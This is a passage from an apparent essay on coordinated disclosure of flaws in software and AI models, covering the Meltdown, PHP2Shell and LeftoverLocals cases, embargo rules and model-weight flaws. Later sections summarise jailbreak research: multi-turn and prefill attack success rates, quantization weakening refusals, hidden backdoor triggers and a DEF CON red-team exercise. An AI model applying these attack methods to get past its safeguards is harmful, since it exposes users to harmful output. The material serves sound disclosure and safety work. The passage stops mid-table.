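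The repair for Meltdown gave the secret away, because Linux is developed in public and the defence had to appear there before the embargo ended. For a while the developers could present it as a fix for a milder problem, since researchers at Graz University of Technology had published an early version for that purpose in 2017. In December, outsiders noticed that the kernel's maintainers were hurrying through a large change that made computers slower, which they would normally have resisted. Then on 26 December an AMD engineer proposed exempting AMD's processors from the change. He explained that they do not make early guesses that reach into protected memory, and from this any expert reader could work out what Intel's processors were doing.

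A blogger pieced much of this together on 1 January, and The Register reported on it the next day. By 3 January an outside researcher had reproduced the attack. Google and the other companies published that day, six days earlier than planned.

It is impressive that so many companies had kept the secret for seven months, but the repairs were still not finished. On 22 January Intel asked computer makers to stop distributing one of its first updates because it caused unexpected restarts. The long wait was also risky, as two other teams, at Graz and Cyberus Technology, found Meltdown independently before it became public.

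### Rules the Linux developers wrote afterwards

In 2019 the Linux kernel developers added a procedure for embargoed hardware flaws to their documentation. A chip maker now reports to a small team on an encrypted mailing list, separate from the list for ordinary security bugs. The developers keep ordinary kernel bugs secret for only a few days, but they accept that a hardware flaw may need much longer because other operating systems are involved.

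The kernel community has no legal body that could sign a confidentiality contract, so its developers work under a memorandum of understanding in which they promise to keep the flaw secret until the agreed date. In return, the chip maker has to tell them which other organisations already know about the flaw or should know. The developers can bring in any specialist they need, as long as they inform the chip maker. Large companies name a contact person before an emergency arises.

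These rules deal directly with Kroah-Hartman's complaint, because everyone who works on the Linux fix works on the same patches in the same place. They also suit inference engines well, because llama.cpp volunteers, like kernel developers, can't sign contracts for their project. A written promise by named people is probably the most a finder can ask for. The promise has no legal force, so the main penalty for breaking it is not being told about the next flaw.

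### Nineteen recipients and 99 days

Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson of the University of Cambridge ran a wide embargo without a large company behind them. In 2021 they found that invisible characters, meant for mixing languages such as English and Arabic, could make the source code a human reviewer sees differ from the code the computer runs. The flaw, which they called Trojan Source, affected most programming languages and the editors and websites where people read code.

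They reported it to 19 companies and organisations under a 99-day embargo. The first group included the makers of products they had tested, and they added others as recipients pointed out who else was affected. All 19 confirmed receiving the report, but only nine committed to releasing a patch. Eleven had bounty programmes, and five of those paid an average of $2,246.

Boucher and Anderson brought in CERT/CC partway through, and its shared platform let vendors discuss the problem with one another. They waited to tell the Linux distributions until less than two weeks before publication because the distributors' list does not accept longer embargoes. The problem stayed secret until 1 November 2021, when the developers of the language Rust released a version that rejected the dangerous characters. The developers had searched every package in Rust's public registry and found no attack.

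The number of commitments was low partly because people disagreed about who was responsible for a fix, as they did over chat templates. Russ Cox, who then led the Go language project, argued publicly that editors and code review tools should show the characters and that compilers were the wrong place for a fix. *Talking Trojan*, Boucher and Anderson's 2022 study of the disclosure, compares how firms and nonprofits responded, and how firms that handled reports themselves differed from those that outsourced the work. These comparisons can't settle much because they cover only 19 recipients and one unusual flaw. The case does show that a finder can keep to a disclosure date even when half the recipients have promised nothing.

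LeftoverLocals was a flaw in graphics chips that could expose a language model's answers. These chips have a small, fast memory that programs use for intermediate results. Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of Trail of Bits found that some chips did not clear this memory between programs, so one program could read what another had left behind. In their demonstration on llama.cpp, one AMD card leaked about 181 megabytes during each query to a model with seven billion parameters, enough to reconstruct the answer with high accuracy.

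From September 2023, CERT/CC coordinated the disclosure among the major makers of graphics chips. The flaw affected chips from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. When Trail of Bits published on 16 January 2024, Imagination had supplied a fix to its customers, Qualcomm had a fix for some devices, Apple had fixed only some of its products, and AMD was still planning its response. Trail of Bits had tried several times to reach Apple through CERT/CC but first heard back on 13 January.

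The maintainers of llama.cpp could do little about this flaw except clear the memory themselves, which would slow the program somewhat. If the finders had reported it only to them, the other programs that run on the same chips would have stayed exposed. Waiting for AMD would have left Apple's and Qualcomm's customers unaware of a risk they could partly reduce by updating.

### PHP in 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs more than 70% of websites by some estimates. On 21 October 2026 its developers fixed two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run code on a server without logging in. In one of them, a request that ran out of memory at the wrong moment could leave half-built data that PHP would later treat as valid.

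A developer first noticed the memory problem in 2024 while working on the results of an outside audit, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Nobody knew how to exploit it, and every possible fix would have caused problems for users or third-party extensions. The security team decided by consensus and could not agree, so work on a fix stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls this a structural failure, and the team has begun moving to majority decisions.

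| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 August | The security firm Calif reports a working attack, and OpenAI reports the same cause independently |
| 24 August | Wiz reports further ways to attack |
| 25 September | Developers submit the fix for review |
| 16 October | Chainguard, a company that supplies secured software packages, hears that something is coming in PHP and finds the flaw itself that night |
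| 17 October | First attempted attacks |
| 20 October, about 15:00 UTC | The two CVE numbers circulate online |
| 21 October, 07:41 UTC | Chainguard publishes fixed packages |
| 21 October, 14:00 UTC | PHP releases the fix |

Daubois (2026) gives the dates for the fix in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, and reports that it changed 390 files. In *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, Barnes (2026) summarises an interview in which the PHP Foundation's security engineer explained that the project publishes source code, while most people install PHP from Debian, Red Hat or a ready-made package. So each distributor had to prepare its own version. Firewall companies such as Cloudflare also needed time to write rules that would protect sites whose owners updated late.

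Several disclosures broke the embargo at around the same time. On 20 October an anonymous post appeared on a news site, and screenshots of it spread after it was removed. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack. The security company watchTowr then confirmed that the flaws were real and posted both CVE numbers. PHP's developers moved the release from Thursday to Wednesday.

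Many operators didn't wait for it. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP rushes out emergency patches for two critical bugs AI found first* that Britain's NCSC and the EU's CERT-EU advised organisations to take systems offline. Those who looked for a milder precaution mostly got bad advice. Daubois found that the most commonly recommended setting protected against only one of the two flaws, and that no write-up he read mentioned the precaution PHP's advisory lists first for the other. If the security team had published even two lines of advice as soon as the leak was certain, operators would have had better guidance than screenshots.

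The long secrecy is hard to judge. Under the last section's rule, a serious flaw that others can easily rediscover gets 30 days. Three organisations reported the PHP flaws within two weeks, so the rule would have set publication for 10 September, 15 days before the developers had a fix ready to review. Attackers would have had about six weeks with a public description of a flaw affecting most of the web. Thirty days was too short here, and a finder should allow an exception when people are working full time on an unusually large repair and operators have no easy way to protect themselves.

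The quick rediscovery may also look more alarming than it was. Calif's audit was part of OpenAI's own programme, so its report and OpenAI's came from the same project and the same company's models. Calif stressed that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model. Chainguard needed only a basic prompt, but it already knew that PHP had a serious flaw to find. This fits Madhavapeddy's warning about rumours and suggests that the hint of 16 October was a partial leak.

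The fix was also incomplete. Seven more critical flaws followed on 19 November, including a gap in the PHP2Shell repair, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* by Arghire (2026). A small group had worked in secret for ten weeks without finding every place where the mistake occurred.

### Whether Chainguard was right to go early

Chainguard's packages appeared six hours and 19 minutes before everyone else's. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, presents both sides but firmly takes PHP's. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, said the company released early because the flaw had been easy to find, much of the news was already public, and other companies in the group had seen exploits in use. He added that the packages were available to anyone, including non-customers.

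Nils Adermann of the PHP Foundation's board replied that nobody had confirmed an exploit. He wrote that the group had seen people probing and failing, and that Chainguard had acted without contacting the PHP team. Lorenc says he notified the group immediately. Nearly 100 vendors were keeping to the same date.

Later reports give Lorenc some support. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) says Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the patch, and Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) gives the same date. An attempt can fail, so this doesn't contradict Adermann. But if somebody outside the group was trying this particular attack on 17 October, the flaw was no longer secret. Barnes objects that somebody is always probing, so an embargo that ended at the first probe would never last. That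 is true of general scanning, but less convincing when the probe matches an unpublished flaw.

Even so, Chainguard chose a poor remedy. Attackers can compare a published package with the old version to find what was fixed, so the release exposed the flaw while other distributors were still preparing their packages. If Lorenc believed that secrecy had failed, he should have pressed for everyone to release at once. PHP's developers say they couldn't have done so on Tuesday because the packages weren't finished, but by Wednesday morning it might have been possible to move the release to an earlier hour.

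In its public notice of 20 October, PHP reserved the right to release early if "evidence of active exploitation" appeared (quoted in Redmond, 2026, *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*). The notice did not define that phrase, and Lorenc and Adermann disagreed about whether the same messages met it. Their disagreement is a good reason to write down the definition on the first day, when nobody has anything to gain from a particular answer.

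### OpenAI's five stages

On the day of the release, OpenAI described its part in leading the two-month effort and proposed a general procedure for flaws that reach many products at once. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, summarises the stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, then build and test a fix. They also use AI models to look for ways around it and for variants.
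2. Organisations that have to prepare get a head start, for example to adapt the fix to an older release or to write firewall rules.
3. The group informs governments.
4. Once the fix and the plans are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, providers and operators.
5. After the release, the group publishes guidance and helps operators install the fix.

OpenAI would choose who hears about a flaw early based on the organisation's role in protecting others, how long it needs to act, and whether it can handle sensitive information. Comparable organisations would have to meet the same criteria, and the maintainers would make the final decision. Each participant would get only what its job requires, from signs of an attack to look for in network logs up to a working demonstration. The group would reconsider the timetable if attackers used the flaw, if it leaked, if a public patch revealed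 it, or if stalled repairs were increasing the danger to users.

The criteria are sensible and would have prevented most of the mistakes in the Spectre case. Debian protects millions of machines and needs days to prepare packages, so it would have qualified easily. Limiting what each party gets also helps, because a wrapper's developers can test a patched engine without seeing the attack.

Informing governments before most distributors is harder to justify. Government agencies run many servers and can warn the public, but some also collect unpublished flaws for spying. In the PHP case, the group told several American bodies, including the White House's Super Intelligence Force, along with international partners. A finder who does the same for an engine with maintainers in China should expect those maintainers to ask which governments know. For most inference engines, the question of whether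 to tell governments early won't arise, since few flaws in them threaten a country's infrastructure.

OpenAI leaves the most difficult questions open, asking for views on how long secrecy should last, how to weigh the benefit of notifying many parties against the risk of leaks, and how to repair old versions that no longer get updates. Under the formula and illustrative leak rate in the section on deadlines, the chance of a leak within two weeks would be about 24% with 100 parties and 2% with eight. Wide notice therefore needs to come very late in the embargo or bring a large benefit.

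### Early notice for paying members

Some companies now sell early fixes. Chainguard launched a coalition called Athena in June 2026, with members such as Cisco, Cloudflare and JPMorganChase. According to Saini's *Security and Vendor response*, members submit flaws that are not yet public, many of them found with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and choose how widely to share each one and how long to keep it secret. Athena removes duplicates, and members receive patched software before the public does. Three weeks after the launch, Chainguard reported that it had processed more than 40,000 vulnerabilities.

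IBM and Red Hat run a similar service, Lightwell, which adapts fixes to the older software versions that large companies still use. One tier is open to anyone who pays an annual subscription, while another was at first limited to financial firms. Red Hat sends the fixes it develops for Lightwell back to the original projects.

The companies argue that attackers can turn a published patch into an attack within hours, so as many systems as possible should be protected before publication. Saini finds this "not obviously wrong" but objects that work on shared software is now done first for those who can pay. Before accepting the practice, Saini would want two figures that no vendor publishes: how long members have a fix before the public project gets it, and what share of the flaws ever leads to a public fix.

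The objection is stronger for open-weight models than for banking software, because a law firm with one server will never join a coalition of banks. Giving members early fixes also increases the danger to everyone else, since each patched copy is another place the flaw can leak from.

Some companies that pay for early notice are also useful to tell early. Cloudflare, a member of Athena, can protect millions of sites with one firewall rule, whereas a bank that patches its own servers protects only itself and its customers. A finder can apply OpenAI's first criterion strictly and give early notice only to those who will pass protection on to other people, whether or not they pay anyone. Operators would then all hear at the same time. vLLM's practice of emailing selected companies a few days ahead is broader, because it includes some that only use the engine. The vLLM team could reduce the unfairness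 by publishing its criteria and, after each release, saying how many companies it told and when.

### Written rules for many parties

FIRST, an international association of security response teams, publishes guidelines that finders can use for disclosure involving many parties, and revised them in 2020. The guidelines describe several types of situation, from a flaw that everybody fixes before publication to one that attackers are using before any fix exists, and suggest what each party should do. Much of the advice is general, such as building relationships before an emergency. The most useful advice is for vendors to look upstream and downstream for others who are affected, use a coordinator when there are many, and prepare from the start for early publication.

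Vultron, a protocol that Allen Householder of CERT/CC published in 2022, is more exact, with rules precise enough for software to be able to follow. It separately tracks each party's progress in handling the report, whether an embargo is in force, and the state of the flaw. The flaw's state has six parts: whether the vendor knows about it, whether a fix is ready, whether users have installed the fix, whether the public knows about the flaw, whether attack code is public, and whether anyone has seen attacks.

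If the public knows about the flaw, attack code is public or attacks have occurred, the parties should not start an embargo and should end any existing one. When they propose different lengths, they should begin with the shortest and then discuss an extension, so that there is always an agreed end date. An existing embargo stays in force while they negotiate a new one. Anyone who joins late has to accept the embargo before getting the details. If a party leaves or publishes, the others should assume the flaw is no longer secret.

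Vultron's rules would have been clearer for the PHP group on 20 October. Under them, the embargo was over by that afternoon because the public knew of the flaws, and the remaining question was how fast everyone could release. A group can still reasonably take a few more hours to finish its packages, as PHP's did, but it should publish advice to operators first, stop treating the flaws as secret, and coordinate a rushed joint release.

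### A plan for one hub, three engines and two wrappers

Suppose a finder discovers that three inference engines accept a false number in the header of a model file, so a doctored file could run code on the machine that opens it. Engines A, B and C each need their own fix. Two wrappers include engine A, and one hub hosts most of the model files that people download. The finder ran an inexpensive model on the code and the model did not find the flaw, so the outer deadline is 90 days. The finder has to contact every party or get CERT/CC to do it.

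The plan starts on a Tuesday and aims for a release exactly 12 weeks later, which leaves six days to spare.

| Day | Who hears | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Maintainers of the three engines, and CERT/CC | The full report, a harmless test file, the names of the other parties and the proposed date |
| 14 | The hub | A way to recognise doctored files, but no working attack |
| 70 | Makers of the two wrappers | Engine A's finished fix, to build and test |
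| 83 | The public | The time of a coming security release, and nothing else |
| 84, at 14:00 UTC | The public | All the fixes, the CVE numbers and one shared advisory |

The finder first asks each engine's maintainers, without giving details, whether they will keep a serious flaw secret until the proposed date, and sends the report when they agree. The three teams then share one private channel. They may write different code, but they should compare their fixes, because a header that engine A now rejects may still get past the check in engine C.

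Although the hub can't repair an engine and won't need its blocking rule until later, it is told on day 14 because only it can search existing uploads for signs that an attacker already knows how to exploit the flaw. The search has to be confidential, because if the hub labelled suspicious files publicly, an attacker could upload variations and learn from the labels what it was looking for. Nobody should send the test file to a public malware-scanning service either, since other customers can often download submitted files.

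The wrappers' developers have nothing to do until engine A's fix exists, and two weeks should be enough to build and test a new version. Telling the hub and these developers later has no downside and slightly lowers the chance of a leak over the 84 days, from about 11% to 8% at the same illustrative leak rate as before.

The fixes must stay out of the public repositories until day 84. The Linux developers could not manage this in 2017. The teams can work in private copies and have somebody run the automated tests on their own machines. They should also not publish an odd-looking part of the change early and hope that nobody notices.

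The public warning comes only one day ahead. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) recommends that such a notice give the date but never the component, the symptom or the versions. Here even the date reveals something, because if three engines announce a security release for the same hour, people can reasonably guess that the problem lies in something they share, and model files would be a likely candidate.

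The parties should agree on day 0 which events will change the date.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The hub finds a doctored file, or an operator reports an attack that matches the flaw | Release the finished fixes within 24 hours, with precautions for the other engines |
| Someone publishes the flaw, or a code change that reveals it | The same |
| One party releases its fix early | Everyone else releases what they have at once |
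| A rumour names an engine but not the flaw | Release as soon as all three engines are ready, and within a week at the latest |
| A second finder reports the flaw | Invite them to join, and release within two weeks |
| Scanners probe servers in ways unrelated to the flaw | Keep the date |
| One engine is late | Wait until day 90 if its fix is nearly finished, otherwise publish without it |

If attackers are using the flaw and no fix is ready, the group should publish the precautions alone, within a day if they work and within seven days in any case. For this flaw, the precaution is to open only files downloaded before a certain date or obtained directly from a developer the operator trusts. The finder should draft the notice of precautions on day 0 and keep it up to date so that it is ready if there is a leak.

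Any party with evidence that an event has occurred should bring it to the shared channel before acting on it. CERT/CC then asks the three engine teams to decide by majority, within 12 hours, whether the event has occurred. If two of them don't answer, CERT/CC decides. The hub and the wrapper maintainers can give their opinion but have no vote, because they don't write the fixes. A majority vote can overrule a team that isn't ready, which is bad for its users, but requiring consensus could let the slowest team set the date.

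One engine's maintainers may refuse any embargo, as Wellnhofer did for libxml2. The finder should then wait until the evening of day 83 to send them the full report and a tested patch. They will have less than a day to review the patch, and some of their users will get the fix late. Telling them on day 0 would be worse, because they would publish the flaw before any of the three engines had a fix.

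## Disclosing flaws in how a model behaves

The maintainers of an engine can release a fix on an agreed day, and operators who install it no longer have the flaw. Nobody can do this for a flaw in a model's weights. The developer can train an improved version, but that is a new model, and every remaining copy of the old one keeps the flaw. By August 2025, people had downloaded the leading American, Chinese and European models about 400 million times from Hugging Face, according to the technology company Cisco.

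Derivative models are even harder to reach with a fix. A programmer who maintains a modified copy of an engine can usually merge a correction into it, but someone who has fine-tuned a model usually has to repeat the training on the new version and test the result, and many hobbyists won't.

A flawed model may refuse harmful requests too rarely, or write insecure code when a prompt mentions a certain subject. It may also have a hidden trigger, a phrase that switches on behaviour someone deliberately trained into it.

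### Who can apply each remedy

| Remedy | Who controls it | What it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | The developer | Old copies and derivative models |
| A corrected chat template or default prompt | The developer, for the official files | Copies with the old template inside, and operators who use their own |
| A filter on requests and answers | Each operator or hosting company | Every other server |
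| A warning on the model's page | The developer or the hub | People who have already downloaded the model |
| Withdrawal | The developer or the hub | Existing copies, including those on other people's pages |

A default prompt, also called a system prompt, is an instruction that the model receives before each conversation. The developer can change it in minutes, but the model may not always follow it. A filter is a separate program, often a small model, that blocks harmful requests or answers. It also works with old weights and derivative models, and an operator can add one without waiting for the developer.

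A hub is right to withdraw a file that somebody built to do harm, but withdrawing a model that only refuses too few harmful requests does more harm than good. It removes the page where a warning could appear and the file researchers need to check the report. The hub could instead show the warning on the page of every model whose `base_model` tag lists the flawed one.

### Flaws that serving introduces

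Sometimes a problem comes from how a model is served rather than from its weights. The template may be wrong, the default prompt may be missing, or compression may have changed the model's behaviour. These flaws can be repaired much like software flaws, so a finder should rule them out before attributing the problem to the weights.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 is a well-documented case. The official guide calls for at least 16 GPUs to run one version of it with long inputs (*Ventor-QTest*, 2026), so many people use a hosting company instead. On Moonshot's own service, the model answered 4,000 test requests and made 1,286 tool calls (structured instructions to other programs), all in the correct format. A developer who then ran the model on vLLM with default settings found the results "broken", according to vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*.

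Moonshot now publishes tests that hosts can run on their own installations. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, adapted from one of them, sends Moonshot's prompts to a host and compares the host's tool calls with those from the official service. Moonshot says in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that it also works with the vLLM and SGLang communities to fix the causes, gives hosts early access to new models, and will keep a public leaderboard of hosts' results.

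This works well for serving flaws, because a fix in vLLM reaches many hosts at once. But Moonshot's tests cover tool calls, images, long answers and coding, so a host could still pass them even if its copy of the model had stopped refusing harmful requests.

Users often can't tell what a host is running. Hosts may compress a model, fine-tune it, add safety layers or rewrite prompts while keeping its name, as *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) points out. *DiFR* (2025) audited public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B against a reference copy and found that some differed from it much more than others. A large difference might mean heavy compression, but it could also come from a different tokenizer or chat template chosen for a harmless reason.

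Testers can also introduce such flaws themselves. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where people compare chatbots. The site initially ran open-weight models without default prompts, and one of them, Chocolatine, needed its own prompt to perform comparably to the others. A finder who tests a model without its default prompt may report a weakness that ordinary users never see.

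### What compression does to refusals

Most people who run models on their own computers use quantized (compressed) copies. The makers of these copies usually check that the answers are still good. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether that check is enough to catch a loss of safety. The study compared quantized copies of six models with the originals, or with the most precise version available. In ten cases, quality held roughly steady or improved while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points.

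| Type of copy | Copies tested | Quality held but refusals fell sharply |
|---|---|---|
| GGUF, about 4 to 8 bits per weight | 22 | 0 |
| GGUF, about 3 bits | 6 | 1 |
| GGUF, about 2 bits | 6 | 2 |
| AWQ, a 4-bit method | 5 | 3 |
| GPTQ, another 4-bit method | 6 | 4 |

The worst case was a GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B, whose refusal rate fell 68 points even though its answers scored better than the original's on a standard quality measure. The size of the drop depends on how refusals are counted. When an AI judge labelled the answers, no GPTQ copy's refusal rate changed by more than 51 points. All the models were small, with about seven billion parameters at most.

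Compression doesn't always weaken refusals. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) tested three small models under a plan registered in advance. The original Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of disguised harmful requests, and its 4-bit copy complied with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. But in a different test, where Kaya supplied the first words of a compliant answer, a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 3B continued with harmful content in 24.2% of cases, compared with 18.0% for the original.

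Kadadekar found that AWQ and GPTQ copies of the same Llama model refused *less*, by more than 20 points. The two studies used different compression tools and different requests, so both results can be right. Larger models may be less affected. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B gave safe answers 83.3% of the time before compression and 78.7% after GPTQ, though its score also varied by about three points between runs. Gemma 7B's score hardly changed.

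To find the cause, Kaya added random errors to the weights, matching the size of the rounding errors from compression. On average these had almost no effect, so the change in behaviour depends on the particular rounding, not just on how much precision the copy loses. The maker of a bad copy can therefore try to repair it with another compression method. Q4_K_M, a slightly larger 4-bit format from llama.cpp, did not change the behaviour of Llama or Qwen. Kadadekar also found only small changes in refusals with this format, though one of his six copies failed his wider safety checks.

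### Testing for a serving flaw

The finder can also swap one part at a time, starting from the developer's recommended set-up of uncompressed weights, the official template and the default prompt. If the problem appears only after a change to one part, the report should go to whoever supplies that part.

One changed answer isn't enough evidence that compression has changed a model's overall behavior. In Kaya's tests, 8-bit copies showed no measurable change in their overall rates of harmful answers, yet the AI judge's verdict still changed on 3% to 10% of requests. The finder should send the same few hundred requests to the original and the compressed copy, then count the disagreements in each direction. In Kaya's test of Llama with 400 requests, the original alone complied with 54 and the 4-bit copy alone complied with 13. If compression had no overall effect, the two numbers should be about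 equal.

The engine that runs a model can also affect its answers. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) compared five ways of running small models on the same hardware and at the same precision. One of them, Ollama, loaded its own copy of the weights, so any difference in its answers could come from either the file or the program.

Besides the engine's version and settings, the report should include a hash of the weight file, the template and the default prompt, because a model's name doesn't identify them.

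### Judging a report against the model card

A model's developer and the person who finds a problem in its weights may disagree about whether it is a flaw, because all models make mistakes. A spam filter that misses one email is working as expected, but a simple trick that gets any email past it is worth reporting. Cattell and colleagues proposed a process called coordinated flaw disclosure to separate such cases.

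They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. The developer states both in an extended version of the model card, the document that describes a model's uses and limits. Intent covers what the model is for and how well it should work, such as detecting malware while wrongly flagging one harmless file in a thousand. Scope includes known problems that the developer can't or won't fix within the next year.

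The same behaviour can therefore be a flaw in one model and not in another. Meta's model card for Llama 2 made detailed claims that a finder could test. Mistral released its first model as a base for others to build on, with a sparse card that made few claims a finder could contradict.

The process has four steps:

1. The finder sends examples of the model's answers and explains which statement in the card they contradict.
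2. The developer checks whether the examples support the report and whether the behaviour violates the card. It can reject examples that give a misleading picture of how the model usually behaves.
3. If the developer rejects the report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine the developer's confidential data.
4. If the report succeeds, the developer keeps the examples and runs them again on later versions, in case the flaw returns.

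Some of this is easier with open weights because anyone can rerun the examples on the same file, which leaves the panel mostly to decide what the developer promised in the model card. Derivative models are harder to judge, because a fine-tuned copy may have a new purpose and no card of its own.

A developer can also avoid reports by promising very little. To prevent this, Cattell and colleagues propose a "common use" clause, which would add any widespread use of a model to the model's scope, whether or not the developer planned for it. Somebody would have to measure how common each use is, but the developer of an open-weight model can't see what people do with their copies. Counting the applications that name the model on a hub might be a workable substitute.

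### What happened at DEF CON

Organisers tried the process at the hacking conference DEF CON in August 2024. According to AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32*, they asked participants for "real model evaluations" instead of the single examples of bad behaviour requested the previous year. Participants tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with a filter called WildGuard.

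McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024), in *To Err is AI*, report that 495 people took part and submitted 200 reports in two days. The organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. They returned most reports at the first check, usually because the finder had shown one example of a known weakness rather than a general failure.

On the first day, the organisers began paying $50 for interesting single examples and $500 for evidence of a systematic flaw. People could mass-produce jailbreaks for the smaller prize, so by that evening jailbreaks qualified only for the larger one. The change frustrated one security engineer who had relied heavily on jailbreaks, but he learned to show systematic flaws and earned $2,350 in all.

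Another participant, Farley, describes the difference between the two kinds of report in *GRT2 Review*. He added nine examples to a rejected report, calculated the percentage of wrong answers and identified the part of the model card he was disputing.

According to OLMo's model card, the model suited all common uses, but a policy researcher showed that it readily gave legal advice, some of it invented. The organisers immediately changed the card to exclude legal advice. The change warns people who read the card carefully, but the model still gives legal advice.

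The organisers also found a flaw in how they served the model. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, their set-up prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, instead of returning a fixed refusal. This made jailbreaks easier, and many of the reports were partly about this set-up. McGregor and colleagues concluded that documentation should describe the whole system, not just the model.

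The trial shows that people without training in statistics can learn to write good reports, at least with experts in the room to help them. It is weaker evidence about independent judgement, because most of the people who ruled on the reports came from OLMo's developer and its safety partner. McGregor and colleagues also leave open what to publish about such flaws, and when.

### Two assessments of open-weight models

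In November 2025 Cisco published *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, a comparison of eight open-weight models. Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) sent each model 1,024 separate harmful prompts and also tested it in longer conversations, usually of five to ten turns. They used 96 harmful aims and five general strategies, such as role-play and gradual escalation.

| Model | Attacks that worked with one prompt | Attacks that worked in a conversation |
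|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.3% | 25.9% |

Attacks spread over a conversation succeeded 1.7 to 8.5 times as often as single-prompt attacks, slightly below the "2× to 10×" in Cisco's summary. A model that refuses a blunt request can still comply after several messages, so single-prompt tests are a poor guide to how a chatbot will behave.

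The exact percentages are less reliable. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, both wrote the attacker's messages and judged the results. The report lists 499 conversations across all models, about 62 for each, but trying every aim with every strategy would take 480 per model. The single prompts came from a private database, so outsiders can't repeat that part of the test. Cisco also sells the kind of protection it recommends.

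Chang and colleagues attribute the differences largely to developers' priorities, saying that Google puts more weight on safety while Meta and Mistral leave more of it to operators. This is plausible, but Google's Gemma is also by far the smallest of the models and may be worse at carrying out a long harmful task.

Neither the report nor Cisco's blog post about it mentions telling the developers first, or any response from them. Telling them first is feasible. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025), which presents an automated attack tool, states that all its findings were reported to the developers before publication. An early warning from Cisco might not have changed much for users, because Mistral had already stated that its model had no moderation mechanisms, and a table of percentages gives attackers little help. But the developers could have used the conversations to train and test their next versions.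 *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that testing is mostly for show unless someone tracks the findings and checks that the fixes work.

Closed models have the same weakness. In May 2026 Cisco reported success rates of 7.9% to 88.3% for conversations with 15 of them, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) reports a larger assessment, covering 50 models from six developers. It studies prefilling, in which whoever runs the model writes the first words of its answer. The main test used 179 clearly harmful requests, mostly about weapons of mass destruction, and 23 kinds of opening with five versions of each. Attackers who could try all of these openings succeeded on nearly every request for most models. They succeeded on 75% of requests even against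 the most resistant of six large recent models.

A request counted as a success if any of 115 attempts worked, so these figures measure how often a persistent attacker succeeds, not how often a single attempt does. Even without prefilling, an updated DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer to 83% of the requests at least once in 115 attempts.

### Whether a jailbreak is worth reporting

A common objection is that disclosing these flaws is pointless for open-weight models, because anyone can strip the safeguards from their own copy. On this view, a criminal doesn't need a jailbreak, and a developer achieves nothing by fixing one.

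The objection is right about people who attack their own copy. Prefilling on one's own computer, for example, gives a person with the weights little they couldn't get by retraining the model. Reports about prefilling are still useful for improving the next version and for deciding whether to release a more dangerous model, but they won't protect anyone from copies already in circulation.

Jailbreaks matter when people use a model on somebody else's server. A student using a school's chatbot can't retrain the model but can type a jailbreak, and the school may have only the model's own refusals to prevent a harmful answer. Compressed models on small devices typically run without a separate safety model or any monitoring, according to *MOMAT* (2026). A report gives operators in these situations a reason to add a filter or choose another model. Prefilling also matters if the server lets outsiders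 write the start of an answer, which the operator can switch off.

The objection also assumes that users want the bad behaviour. Users don't want a model that gives wrong drug doses or writes insecure code, and people who download a compressed copy don't expect it to refuse less than the original. An attacker can even build a model that behaves badly only after someone else compresses it, as Egashira and colleagues showed in work that Kaya cites. In all these cases the flaw harms the user, who would gladly install a correction.

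A flaw is worth reporting if it could harm someone who has no control over the weights and hasn't agreed to the risk, even if other people could easily remove the model's safeguards.

### How much detail to publish

A method that gets past one model's refusals often gets past others'. In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025), an automated attack tried to obtain 100 kinds of harmful behaviour from ten models. It obtained 79 of the behaviours from at least eight models, and 19 from all ten. The attack works through conversation, so its wording can vary, and the results don't show that one fixed prompt works on every model. Still, if a method works on models from two developers, the finder should assume that it works on other developers' models too, and report it to every developer whose models are likely to be affected.

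With ordinary software, the finder can publish the technical details once most users have updated. Old weights never update, so a working prompt stays useful to attackers for as long as people run the model. The disclosure deadline should therefore be for publishing a warning, not the prompt itself. Thirty days seems reasonable for a serious jailbreak that works on many models, because operators can add a filter without waiting for new weights. Cattell and colleagues cite a team that allowed longer, waiting 90 days after telling OpenAI how to make ChatGPT repeat its training data.

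| Situation | What to publish |
|---|---|
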